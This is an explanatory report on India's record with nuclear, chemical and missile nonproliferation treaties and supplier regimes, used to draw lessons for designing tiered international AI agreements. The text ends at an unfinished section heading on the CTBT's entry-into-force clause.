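# India's record with nonproliferation treaties and export control regimes as a guide to AI agreements

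## Which agreements make up India's record, and what counts as a tiered AI obligation?

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles that carry them, from spreading to more states. Governments pursue it through binding treaties and informal groups of supplier states that coordinate their exports of sensitive goods. India has never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) or signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), but it is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three of the four main supplier groups, but the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), has not admitted it.

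India's record of refusing some unequal arrangements and accepting others bears on artificial intelligence because people who design international rules for AI often look to arms control for models. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI, and one issue they raised was the unequal treatment of states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology, and they expect designers of AI institutions to face the same tension between leading powers and other states.

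### Treaties, regimes and adherence

A treaty binds its parties under international law. A state usually joins by signing, which signals intent, and later ratifying, which makes the duties binding on it once the treaty is in force. Some treaties take effect only after particular states ratify. The CTBT, for example, requires ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear technology. The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO (2026), counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. Nine of the 44 had still not ratified, so the treaty is not in force.

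An export control regime is looser than a treaty. Supplier states agree on a common list of sensitive items and on guidelines for exporting them, and each government then writes the list into its own law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies for a licence to its own government, which alone decides. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes itself as an "informal political understanding" that places no legally binding obligations on members and has no regime-wide means of checking compliance. Its members coordinate mostly through consultation. If one has refused an export, the others are expected to talk to it before they consider selling the same item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group refers to "participating governments" rather than "members" because no treaty created it.

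These guidelines also affect states that had no part in writing them, whenever those states try to buy from a government that follows them. Brockmann (2025) observes in *The Australia Group at 40* that the group's guidelines and lists for chemical and biological exports serve as de facto international standards.

A state can also follow a regime's rules without joining it, which is called adherence. To adhere to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a state sends the head of the IAEA a letter, intended for publication, promising to follow them. According to the group's *Adherence* page, the group does not verify the promise, and adherence brings "no rights or privileges", though a government must adhere before it can participate in the group. India adhered on 9 May 2016 and Pakistan nine days later.

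Membership adds a say in decisions and a part in the confidential exchange of information about refused exports and suspicious buyers, but not necessarily access to technology. MTCR members have explicitly affirmed that joining entitles no one to buy missile technology from another member, and the guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and exports to outsiders.

All four regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block any decision, including the admission of a new member. Each new member gains the same power as soon as it joins. Wasil and colleagues report accusations, for example, that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms.

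### The seven agreements

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, aims to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* page, 191 states have joined. Five are classed as nuclear-weapon states because they had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and the rest are non-nuclear-weapon states. The five commit to pursuing disarmament, while the others forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspection and accounting for nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as outside the treaty, and notes that they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

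The CTBT bans all nuclear test explosions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It also requires parties to destroy any they hold and empowers an inspectorate in The Hague to check compliance.

Among the export control regimes, the MTCR dates from 1987 and focuses on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* page traces it to a declaration of December 1995. The Australia Group covers the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, and its *Activities* page mentions 89 chemical precursors, along with pathogens and production equipment.

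The NSG keeps two lists. One covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whose export requires safeguards. The other covers dual-use goods that could help a weapons programme. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered on behalf of the group's chair, explains that these controls add to the NPT because the treaty's own export clause does not cover technology, such as the design of a reactor, or dual-use equipment. The group was formed after India, which is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognises, set off a nuclear explosion in 1974.

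The dates of India's admissions come from the regimes' own announcements: the MTCR's *Chairs' statement on the accession of the Republic of India* (2016), the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017) and an Australia Group press release (2018). The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), usually called the NSG waiver, allowed participating governments to supply India's safeguarded civil facilities. India later applied to join, but the NSG's June 2016 plenary ended without a decision (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*). In 2025, India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament in *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* that the application was still under consideration and that India's position on the NPT had not changed.

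| Agreement | What it controls | How it divides states | India's position | Date of position | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Spread of nuclear weapons | Five nuclear-weapon states; all other parties forgo the weapons | Refused to join | 1968; unchanged in July 2025 | In force; India outside |
| CTBT | Nuclear test explosions | Same ban for all parties; 44 listed states must ratify before it takes effect | Refused to sign | 1996 | Not in force; India had not signed in July 2026 |
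| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Same ban for all parties; holders of stocks must destroy them | Joined | Signed 1993, ratified 1996 | In force; India a party |
| MTCR | Missiles, drones and related technology | Members decide; outsiders may adhere; same export guidelines towards both | Joined | 27 June 2016 | Member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Members, admitted on stated criteria, and non-members | Joined | 8 December 2017 | Member; took the plenary chair in 2023 |
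| Australia Group | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Members, who must be parties to the treaties banning both kinds of weapon, and non-members | Joined | 19 January 2018 | Member |
| NSG | Nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use exports | Participants and outsiders; full safeguards as a condition of supply to non-nuclear-weapon states | Adheres to the guidelines; seeks to participate | Waiver September 2008; adherence 9 May 2016 | Outside; application undecided in July 2025 |

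India has not consistently refused rules that treat states differently and accepted rules that treat them alike, though the NPT row alone might suggest that pattern. India stayed out of the test ban, which puts the same prohibition on every party. It adopted the NSG's guidelines for its own exports, although they require full safeguards only from non-nuclear-weapon states. By then, the waiver had already exempted India from that condition as a buyer. How well the pattern holds depends largely on what counts as unequal. Indian governments use "discriminatory" to describe an agreement that gives some states permanent rights and denies them to others, and critics can call a text discriminatory in that sense even when it looks even-handed.

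### Three ways to tier an AI agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The category moves: a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Rule-makers who want something firmer often turn to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the large language models behind today's chatbots, a common estimate is

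training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can work this out before training begins, which makes it convenient for regulation. As a measure of capability it is rough. Better algorithms and data can produce the same ability from fewer operations, and the count leaves out the computing a finished model uses when it works at length on a problem.

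A tiered obligation is a duty that differs between groups of states or developers under one agreement. An agreement can draw these groups in at least three ways. The examples here are invented for simplicity.

- **Status-based tier.** A named list, an alliance or a past date fixes the group, and no state can enter it by its own conduct. Suppose an agreement let five named countries train frontier models and forbade the practice to all others. The NPT's cut-off date of 1967 works in this way.
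- **Threshold-based obligation.** The duty begins when an AI system passes a stated level of capability or training compute, whoever builds it. An agreement might require any developer, in any country, to submit a model for outside testing once its training passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The MTCR's figures of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres are a rough parallel, except that they sort missiles for export rather than impose duties on whoever builds them.
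- **Access condition.** Only states that join or comply may obtain a technology. A government might, for instance, have to admit inspectors to its data centres before its companies could buy advanced AI chips. The NSG's demand for safeguards before supply has this form.

Real agreements mix these types of tier. The NSG's demand is an access condition, but it applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it relies on the NPT's status-based tier. A compute threshold could likewise be worded neutrally but set so high that it covers developers in only two countries. It would still differ from a list of named countries, because developers in a third country would have the same duty and rights as soon as they trained a large enough model.

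Admission by consensus is harder to classify. NTI describes Wassenaar membership as nondiscriminatory for any country that meets the criteria, which include effective export controls. A government can in principle meet these criteria by its own effort, but a single member can still block a candidate that has met all of them. A tier with this admission rule may therefore stay closed to a country that qualifies, and an AI agreement could easily have the same problem.

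### What past conduct can show

The question is how we should expect a state to respond to a new agreement with unequal rules, given how it responded to earlier ones, and how confident we should be.

India's record is useful for ruling out general claims about its behavior. For example, India has followed the NSG's guidelines since 2016 without being a member, which disproves the claim that it never follows rules it had no vote on. India still refused to join the NPT 57 years after the treaty opened for signature, and a refusal that lasts through so many governments is better evidence of a settled view than a single conference vote.

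But seven agreements make a small sample, and they are not independent. India's three regime admissions fell within nineteen months of one another. The Australia Group admits only parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention and, according to its *Membership* page, allows no exemptions from its criteria, so India's admission depended on its earlier decision to join the convention. The entries also don't all reflect Indian decisions. India declined to join the NPT, but it is outside the NSG because other governments have failed to agree on admitting it, so its absence is better evidence of their positions than of what India would accept.

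Refusals are also hard to interpret. Joining the NPT would require India to accept an unequal division of states and to give up its nuclear weapons. Its refusal alone does not show which of the two mattered, or whether either would have been enough on its own. Comparing the NPT with agreements that have only one of these features helps somewhat, as do official explanations from the time, though diplomats choose their arguments partly to persuade.

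Differences between nuclear technology and AI also limit the comparison. States build and own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI models, and a model can be copied within hours, unlike a reactor. A nuclear test is a rare event that instruments can often detect from far away, while a limit on training compute would apply to commercial activity inside ordinary-looking data centres. India might object to the inspections this required, or accept them, for reasons that never came up in nuclear negotiations.

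## Why did India refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Indian diplomats argued over drafts of the treaty for about three years before their government rejected it. Their speeches and amendments, and secret notes that officials wrote in 1968, help separate two possible motives: dislike of the unequal terms and a wish to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

### What India asked for

The talks took place mainly in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee that the United States and the Soviet Union had created in 1961 and chaired together. Five members belonged to NATO, five to the Warsaw Pact, and eight, including India, to neither bloc, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified history. France left its seat empty and China was not a member, so two of the five nuclear powers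 took no part in the drafting.

Each superpower submitted a draft in 1965. The non-aligned members objected that the drafts restrained states without nuclear weapons and demanded little of the states that had them, and they took their case to the UN General Assembly. On 19 November 1965 the Assembly adopted Resolution 2028 (XX), which set five principles for the treaty. As IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from a New Delhi defence institute, summarises them, the treaty should:

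- leave no loopholes through which states could proliferate;
- embody an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations;
- be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular;
- contain workable provisions to make it effective;
- leave states free to conclude regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of their territories.

India's chief negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, relied mostly on the second and third principles. In a short speech on 27 June 1967, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he complained that other delegations kept misreading them. He said "balance" meant that all parties should stop producing nuclear weapons, which he thought was the only way to solve the problem, and not that the nuclear powers owed the others compensation for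 staying unarmed. He called a halt in production "non-armament" rather than disarmament, because it would not remove a single weapon, and said that every country must take on the same duty in a treaty on non-armament. Disarmament was a separate principle and would need its own provisions.

India objected to unequal duties but said it would accept unequal arsenals for the time being. Under Trivedi's plan, the five nuclear powers would have kept the weapons they already had, India would have had none, and no country would have made any more. Trivedi admitted that such a treaty would only freeze the nuclear threat at its existing level.

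In July 1966 the US delegation proposed that non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear work. It saw no use in inspecting the nuclear powers' peaceful work unless everyone agreed to stop producing material for weapons. According to the US Department of State history, Trivedi replied privately that India could accept the US proposal as part of general and complete disarmament, and he repeated his own proposal to stop producing this material. In October, William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, still believed that India would eventually accept safeguards.

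On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty, with the safeguards article still blank. Trivedi answered five weeks later with the fullest statement of India's position, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). Much of it was drafting advice. He suggested that the article on manufacture have "each State party" promise not to make nuclear weapons from then on. If the safeguards article singled out non-nuclear-weapon states, he suggested deleting the words that did so.

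He wanted inspectors to concentrate on the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because mines and reactors posed no military danger without them. India had its own plutonium separation plant at Trombay, near Bombay, so these inspections would have covered an Indian facility. If others wanted wider inspection, India would accept that too, provided it applied to every nation. But India risked little by making the offer, because the nuclear powers were unlikely to agree.

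### Who has to do what under the treaty

The final text, which opened for signature in July 1968, kept the division that Trivedi had attacked.

| Article | Duty or rule | Who bears it | What Trivedi had asked for in September 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives to anyone; not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them | Nuclear-weapon states | Attention also to stationing weapons abroad and training foreign troops to use them; a ban on helping other nuclear powers; no mention of peaceful explosives |
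| II | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | Non-nuclear-weapon states | A ban on manufacture for every party |
| III | To accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; to export to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspection; all parties follow the export rule | The same controls for every party |
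| IV | A right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", within the limits of Articles I and II; a duty to help others use it | All parties | No limits on peaceful development, including peaceful explosions |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All parties | Ideally a programme of disarmament; failing that, an article declaring the nuclear powers' resolve to disarm |
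| IX(3) | Defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Sorts states into the two groups | Nothing |

Article VI roughly matches India's fallback request, and its duty to negotiate is arguably firmer than the "solemn resolve" that Trivedi had suggested. The drafters made no concessions on manufacture or safeguards. The United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to admit inspectors to their civil plants, but the treaty does not require them to.

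India also lost the argument about peaceful explosions, meaning the use of nuclear devices for work such as mining or digging canals. The superpowers' earlier drafts had dealt only with weapons. The 1967 draft added "other nuclear explosive devices", which barred states without nuclear weapons from developing any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes. Article V offered these states the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them.

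Article IX(3) closed the group of nuclear-weapon states to newcomers, because its cut-off date for testing had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. China qualified because it had tested in October 1964. India had not tested by the cut-off, and nothing it did later could change its status. The parties could in theory amend the date, but only by a majority that included all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board at the time of the amendment. Trivedi complained about this "double veto".

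Leonard Weiss, an American arms control specialist, judges in *India and the NPT* (2010) that the treaty's cut-off date probably fixed India's position for good. Trivedi's long speech of September 1967 offers little direct support for this, since he did not ask for a later date or for a place among the nuclear-weapon states. But he was denying any interest in the bomb, so he could hardly have protested in public that the date shut India out, and his silence proves little either way.

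### The argument from discrimination

The full argument comes partly from Trivedi's speeches and partly from India's explanation of its vote in 1968. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The threat to states without nuclear weapons comes from the arsenals that already exist.
2. New nuclear states appear because the existing ones go on producing weapons. Trivedi recalled that British and French delegates had warned of this in the 1950s, and that France and then China had since joined the list.
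3. A treaty against proliferation should therefore stop production everywhere, with the same duty for every party.
4. The NPT forbids production only to states that have no nuclear weapons. The other five may enlarge their arsenals.
5. No state can move from the lower group to the upper one, and Article VI sets no date by which the upper group must disarm.
6. The treaty therefore gives a few states a lasting privilege and leaves the rest less secure, so a state in India's position should not join.

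The fourth and fifth premises describe the text accurately. The second is a prediction, and people who accept the other premises can still reject it.

India's most quoted phrase for the complaint, "nuclear apartheid", seems to have originated in a dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions. IDSA traces "atomic apartheid" to Ambassador M. A. Husain, at committee meetings in May 1967 and February 1968 where India attacked an American proposal to provide such explosions as a commercial service. But Trivedi headed the delegation in the summer of 1967, and Firstpost's *Nuclear Security Summit* credits him with "nuclear apartheid". FPIF's *Is It's Not Fair a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* suggests that the politician Jaswant Singh may have been the first to apply the phrase to weapons, in 1998, but India was using the language of apartheid some thirty years earlier.

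Some of the treaty's defenders conceded that it was unequal and supported it anyway. Sweden had pressed for disarmament in the same committee, and its delegate told a United Nations disarmament meeting in the 1970s that the treaty was "discriminatory by nature" but that its purpose still deserved the support of the whole world.

That purpose was to keep the number of nuclear states small, and the defenders thought the states that renounced the weapons would benefit most. A speaker told the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 1966 that if one country built a bomb, its neighbours would feel compelled to follow, so renunciation was the best form of security and not a sacrifice. Defenders could also point to the two bargains Weiss describes, in which non-nuclear states renounced weapons in return for the disarmament promise in Article VI and accepted safeguards in return for the access to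 civil technology in Article IV. The superpowers also argued that insisting on an end to production would only delay the treaty, since the nuclear powers would not agree to it.

Trivedi replied in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that if it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to stop, it was just as unrealistic to expect enthusiasm from unarmed countries living under a nuclear threat. He also argued that the failure to reach a good agreement was no reason to sign a bad one. In 1968, India called the disarmament promise in Article VI an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

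Trivedi's causal claim has held up poorly, since the nuclear powers kept producing weapons for years, yet few new nuclear states appeared. After India's 1974 test, the CIA identified ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, but only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired the weapons, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. South Africa later dismantled its own. India's doubts about Article VI have held up much better, because all five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals.

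The argument about neighbours applied poorly to China, which had already tested a bomb, and Indian restraint could not undo that. It applied better to Pakistan, which got the bomb after India's explosion, although it had started its programme two years before that explosion.

### China, guarantees and the nuclear option

Indian leaders had considered the military use of nuclear energy since well before the treaty. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru said in 1948 that India should develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but that pious sentiments would not stop the nation from using it otherwise if compelled. In 1956 Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear programme, warned the conference drafting the IAEA's statute against a world of atomic "haves" and "have-nots". India was then also resisting international control over plutonium stocks. Weiss takes this as early evidence that India wanted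 a weapons option, which would mean that its complaint about inequality and its interest in weapons developed together.

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear device two years later. Bhabha then argued on the radio for a nuclear deterrent. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed nuclear weapons, but agreed as a compromise to let scientists pursue the capacity for a "peaceful nuclear explosive". So before either superpower had submitted a draft treaty, India was already working towards a device that Article II would have forbidden.

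In public, the government kept to its policy of restraint. The foreign minister, Swaran Singh, told parliament's lower house, the Lok Sabha (1966), that supporting disarmament would serve India's security better than building its own weapons. China exploded a thermonuclear device in June 1967, and ten days later Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that India's policy had not changed.

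The obvious alternative to an Indian bomb was a security guarantee from the nuclear powers. In April 1967 L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, visited Moscow, Washington and London to seek one. India wanted a credible guarantee written into the treaty, but Jha did not get it. The nuclear powers chose instead to offer assurances to the treaty's signatories through UN Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968.

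In the Kosygin offer, the Soviet Union proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties that had none on their soil. Foster said privately that this would not help India, because China would not adhere. Some Indian politicians doubted all foreign promises. In the Lok Sabha (1968), a speaker recalled a fellow member's complaint that no country had fully supported India when China attacked in 1962 or Pakistan in 1965.

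Trivedi was unenthusiastic about guarantees even soon after Jha's mission. In September 1967 he said that assurances were "not the same thing as security" and should come second to a halt in production. By April 1968, officials seem to have regarded new guarantees as a nuisance. In a note that IDSA found among the papers of the prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, Husain advised the government not to overplay the Chinese threat in the UN debate. He warned that if India did, the nuclear powers might offer more assurances to win its signature, and the public might demand a bomb.

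The notes of April 1968 are the best evidence for the view that India's public case was partly a cover:

- Husain treated the refusal to sign as settled and advised against proposing amendments, since that might imply a promise to sign if others accepted them.
- He doubted two of India's main arguments. It would be hard, he thought, to justify demanding disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons, and the distinction between peaceful and military explosives was "scientifically untenable". He still wanted to keep the complaint about the nuclear powers' growing arsenals, because it would help to justify the decision.
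- A committee of senior officials said that India should vote for any improvement to the disarmament provisions and then explain that it did not go far enough.
- Haksar's covering note said that India should judge the treaty by the standard it applied to all political events, its own interests. The instructions that he passed on spoke of keeping India's options open.

IDSA concludes that India used an idealistic posture to disguise its pursuit of national interests. This is somewhat stronger than the notes support. Officials wrote them after India's amendments had failed, to plan how to present a decision they had already made, so the notes are little evidence of what Trivedi hoped for in 1966 or 1967. Haksar also listed the familiar objections about unequal inspection and unrestrained arsenals in a paper for his own prime minister, which suggests that the leadership took those objections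 seriously.

A harder problem for the discrimination argument is that India might not have signed even the treaty Trivedi proposed. China had already declared that it completely opposed any non-proliferation treaty. If India had signed and the other four nuclear powers had accepted a production halt, India would have renounced nuclear weapons while China kept building them. Trivedi himself called China's position "vital" to a country like India. Unequal duties and the Chinese threat were probably each enough to keep India out in 1968.

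On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained, as Haksar's instructions required. It had decided to stay out of the treaty without obstructing it for others, and Husain had advised against needlessly offending Washington and Moscow.

### The 1974 test and the suppliers' answer

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan and described it as peaceful. The claim was consistent with what Trivedi had said about peaceful explosions in 1967, and India had signed no treaty that forbade the test. But the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had provided the reactor, and the United States had sold the heavy water for it. Weiss notes that the American sale required peaceful use but included no safeguards. The suppliers had relied on India's word, and India defined "peaceful" more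 broadly than they did.

India was outside the NPT, so supplier governments could not accuse it of breaking the treaty. They controlled their own exports instead. A 1974 "trigger list" specified the nuclear items that exporters should sell only under IAEA safeguards. Supplier governments also began to meet as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In 1968, when Husain was still hoping to preserve the chance of French nuclear assistance, refusing the treaty had seemed likely to do India little harm. Now the harm was greater, and Weiss writes of cut-offs in nuclear trade that lasted for decades, significantly slowed India's nuclear power programme and harmed other high-technology industries. India's continued refusal to sign despite this is better evidence of a firm position than its abstention in 1968, but a determination to keep the bomb would explain it as well as a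 principle would.

### After the indefinite extension

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Until then, a defender of the treaty could plausibly call its two-tier arrangement provisional. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which made the arrangement permanent.

The same conference failed to agree on a declaration about how well states had carried out the treaty. *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* cites the scholar Cecilia Albin's judgement that disputes over Article VI were the most important reason. Even Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, wrote in his memoirs that there was little hope for nonproliferation under "the rules of nuclear apartheid". Others therefore saw the same problem as India, but most of these critics had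 joined the treaty.

India had no vote on the extension and treated it as proof of what it had been saying since the 1960s. Singh, then a senior adviser to the prime minister, wrote in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), after India's nuclear tests that year, that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. He argued that the indefinite and unconditional extension perpetuated nuclear weapons in the hands of five countries. Singh was defending the tests, so he had a motive to blame the treaty. But the extension did remove the last occasion built into the treaty on which the parties could have let the two tiers lapse.

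While India has stayed outside, the treaty's members have found it increasingly hard to agree. Their 2026 Review Conference, which closed in New York on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without a consensus document.

That is an awkward sort of vindication for India. In a commentary summarised in VCDNP's *Memo from New York* (2026), the analyst Sanaa Alvira argues that India benefits from the treaty even though it never joined. The treaty provides what little multilateral pressure there is on China's nuclear expansion, and much of India's standing as a responsible nuclear power comes from voluntarily following the treaty's norms. If the treaty weakens, she warns, India could lose some of that pressure on China and some of its own standing.

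## Why did India join the chemical weapons ban but reject the nuclear test ban?

India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996. A week later it voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the UN General Assembly. The same coalition government made both decisions. Diplomats negotiated both treaties in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and each applies the same prohibition to all its parties. So neither a change of government nor a general hostility to arms control can explain why India treated them differently.

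### What the chemical convention demands

Any party that holds chemical weapons must declare them to the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and destroy them under its supervision. The great powers had the most to destroy. Russia had destroyed 39,967 tonnes of chemical agent by 2017, according to SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, puts the total destroyed at 72,304 tonnes from eight states. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

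Verification extends to ordinary industry. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and plants that handle them must admit inspectors even in states that never had chemical weapons. As IDSA (2007) explains, inspectors check that nobody diverts dual-use chemicals to weapons or hides a weapons programme in a civilian plant. According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010), they made 208 industry inspections that year, and India was one of six countries that together hosted more than half.

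A party that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on the other's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection. No party had demanded a challenge inspection by the end of 2009.

Staying outside the convention limits a country's chemical trade. Parties may not sell chemicals on the first two schedules to non-parties, and they need assurances about end use before selling those on the third. NTI's *India Chemical Overview* describes chemicals as a major sector of the Indian economy that includes trade in dual-use products. India therefore had a commercial reason to join, whatever it thought of the convention's fairness.

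### India's undeclared stockpile

In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly renounced chemical weapons, and India joined the convention presenting itself as a state that had none. In June 1997, two months after the convention took effect, it declared a stockpile. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, still described this as a small experimental research activity, but it was 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, according to IDSA's *India Finishes Destruction of its CW Arsenal*, which calls the arsenal rudimentary. Less than 2 per cent of the agent was in artillery shells, and the rest was in bulk containers.

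IDSA's *India and its Obligations* records that India had destroyed 53 per cent of the stockpile by March 2006, including all the filled shells. India then asked for a two-year extension of the original April 2007 deadline. According to the OPCW, it finished on 16 March 2009, six weeks before the extended deadline of 28 April, and was the third state to destroy everything it had declared. By the end of that year, Russia had destroyed about 46 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons and the United States about 69 per cent.

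The OPCW's totals are consistent with the figure of 1,044 tonnes. Subtracting the Russian and American amounts from the total destroyed in that category by the end of 2009 leaves about 1,668 tonnes for India, Albania and a third state that asked the organisation not to name it. The same subtraction for 2009 alone suggests that India destroyed its last 16 tonnes or so that year.

India made its declaration before Pakistan had ratified the convention. Pakistan called the news "very serious and disturbing" and ratified in October 1997. Mistry found that no major Indian party publicly opposed the declaration, although some newspaper commentators thought it had damaged India's credibility.

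Indian diplomats have held the convention up as a model. India's ambassador to the OPCW called it unique and non-discriminatory in the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *National Statement delivered by Ambassador of India at the 81st Session* (2016). India also called for non-discriminatory implementation of the articles on peaceful uses and trade in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW* (2026). It was probably objecting to extra export restrictions like those the Australia Group coordinates.

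### Forty years of support for a test ban

India's opposition to the CTBT reversed a long-standing policy. In April 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation, Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. In 1963, less than a year after its defeat by China, India signed the partial test ban, which forbids tests everywhere except underground. According to Mistry, India was the first state to ratify it. India wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1960s and 1970s, but in 1985 it and five other non-nuclear states offered to host verification arrangements on their territories. In December 1993 it co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution calling for a comprehensive treaty, along with the United States and more than a hundred other states.

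When the talks opened in 1994, India wanted a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. The nuclear powers were looking for exceptions. Russia, for example, wanted to permit explosions of up to ten tons. India did not ask for a ban on laboratory work, although some non-aligned states did. It said that disarmament was important but did not make it a condition for signing. It also said that "key" countries had to be in the treaty from the start, which Mistry takes as a sign that India expected to be one of them.

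### How India's terms hardened

India began to ask for more after the NPT's indefinite extension in May 1995. Prime Minister Narasimha Rao complained that the nuclear powers had won the extension without even stating an intention to abolish their weapons. In January 1996 Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the conference, demanded that the test ban be tied to the elimination of all nuclear weapons "in a time-bound framework". According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, India submitted three working papers that linked the treaty's preamble and entry into force to a disarmament timetable. Ghose later said that India was insisting only on a commitment to start negotiations and finish them within a reasonable period, not on particular dates.

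India also wanted a wider ban. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reports that India wanted the word "explosion" dropped from the treaty's central clause so that the ban would cover subcritical tests. In these tests, scientists compress plutonium or uranium with conventional explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. A state can use them, along with computer simulation, to check its existing weapons and perhaps to improve them.

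India's complaint had a technical basis. A state that has exploded many devices can check its simulations against real results. The United States had conducted 1,030 tests before the treaty, by the count in The New Indian Express' *Cloud on the nuclear horizon*, and India had conducted one. The same ban would therefore have left the two countries in very different positions.

But a ban on laboratory work would have been almost impossible to check. Inspectors would have had to watch test sites and research laboratories around the clock, and Mistry judges that most states would have refused to allow this. India itself had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993, but by early 1996 it was arguing that the ban should not be limited to what could be verified. John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, replied that keeping old designs safe was very different from developing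 new ones with confidence. He said a ban on explosions alone would end or severely constrain projects such as the X-ray laser powered by a nuclear blast. He also thought that making the test ban depend on a disarmament timetable was a sure way to get neither.

Many governments shared India's complaints but signed the test ban anyway. Colombia called the preamble weak on disarmament, and Canada also wanted stronger language. Most of these states had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so a test ban required little more of them, while India still had a nuclear option to lose.

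In March 1996, India still said that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. On 20 June, Ghose announced that India could not subscribe to the treaty, this time citing national security. According to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996), she said that neighbouring states were continuing their weapon programmes, openly or in secret, so India would accept no restraint on its own capability while other countries refused to eliminate their weapons. She also rejected the idea that some countries could legitimately rely on nuclear weapons while denying that right to others.

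### The clause that made India's ratification necessary

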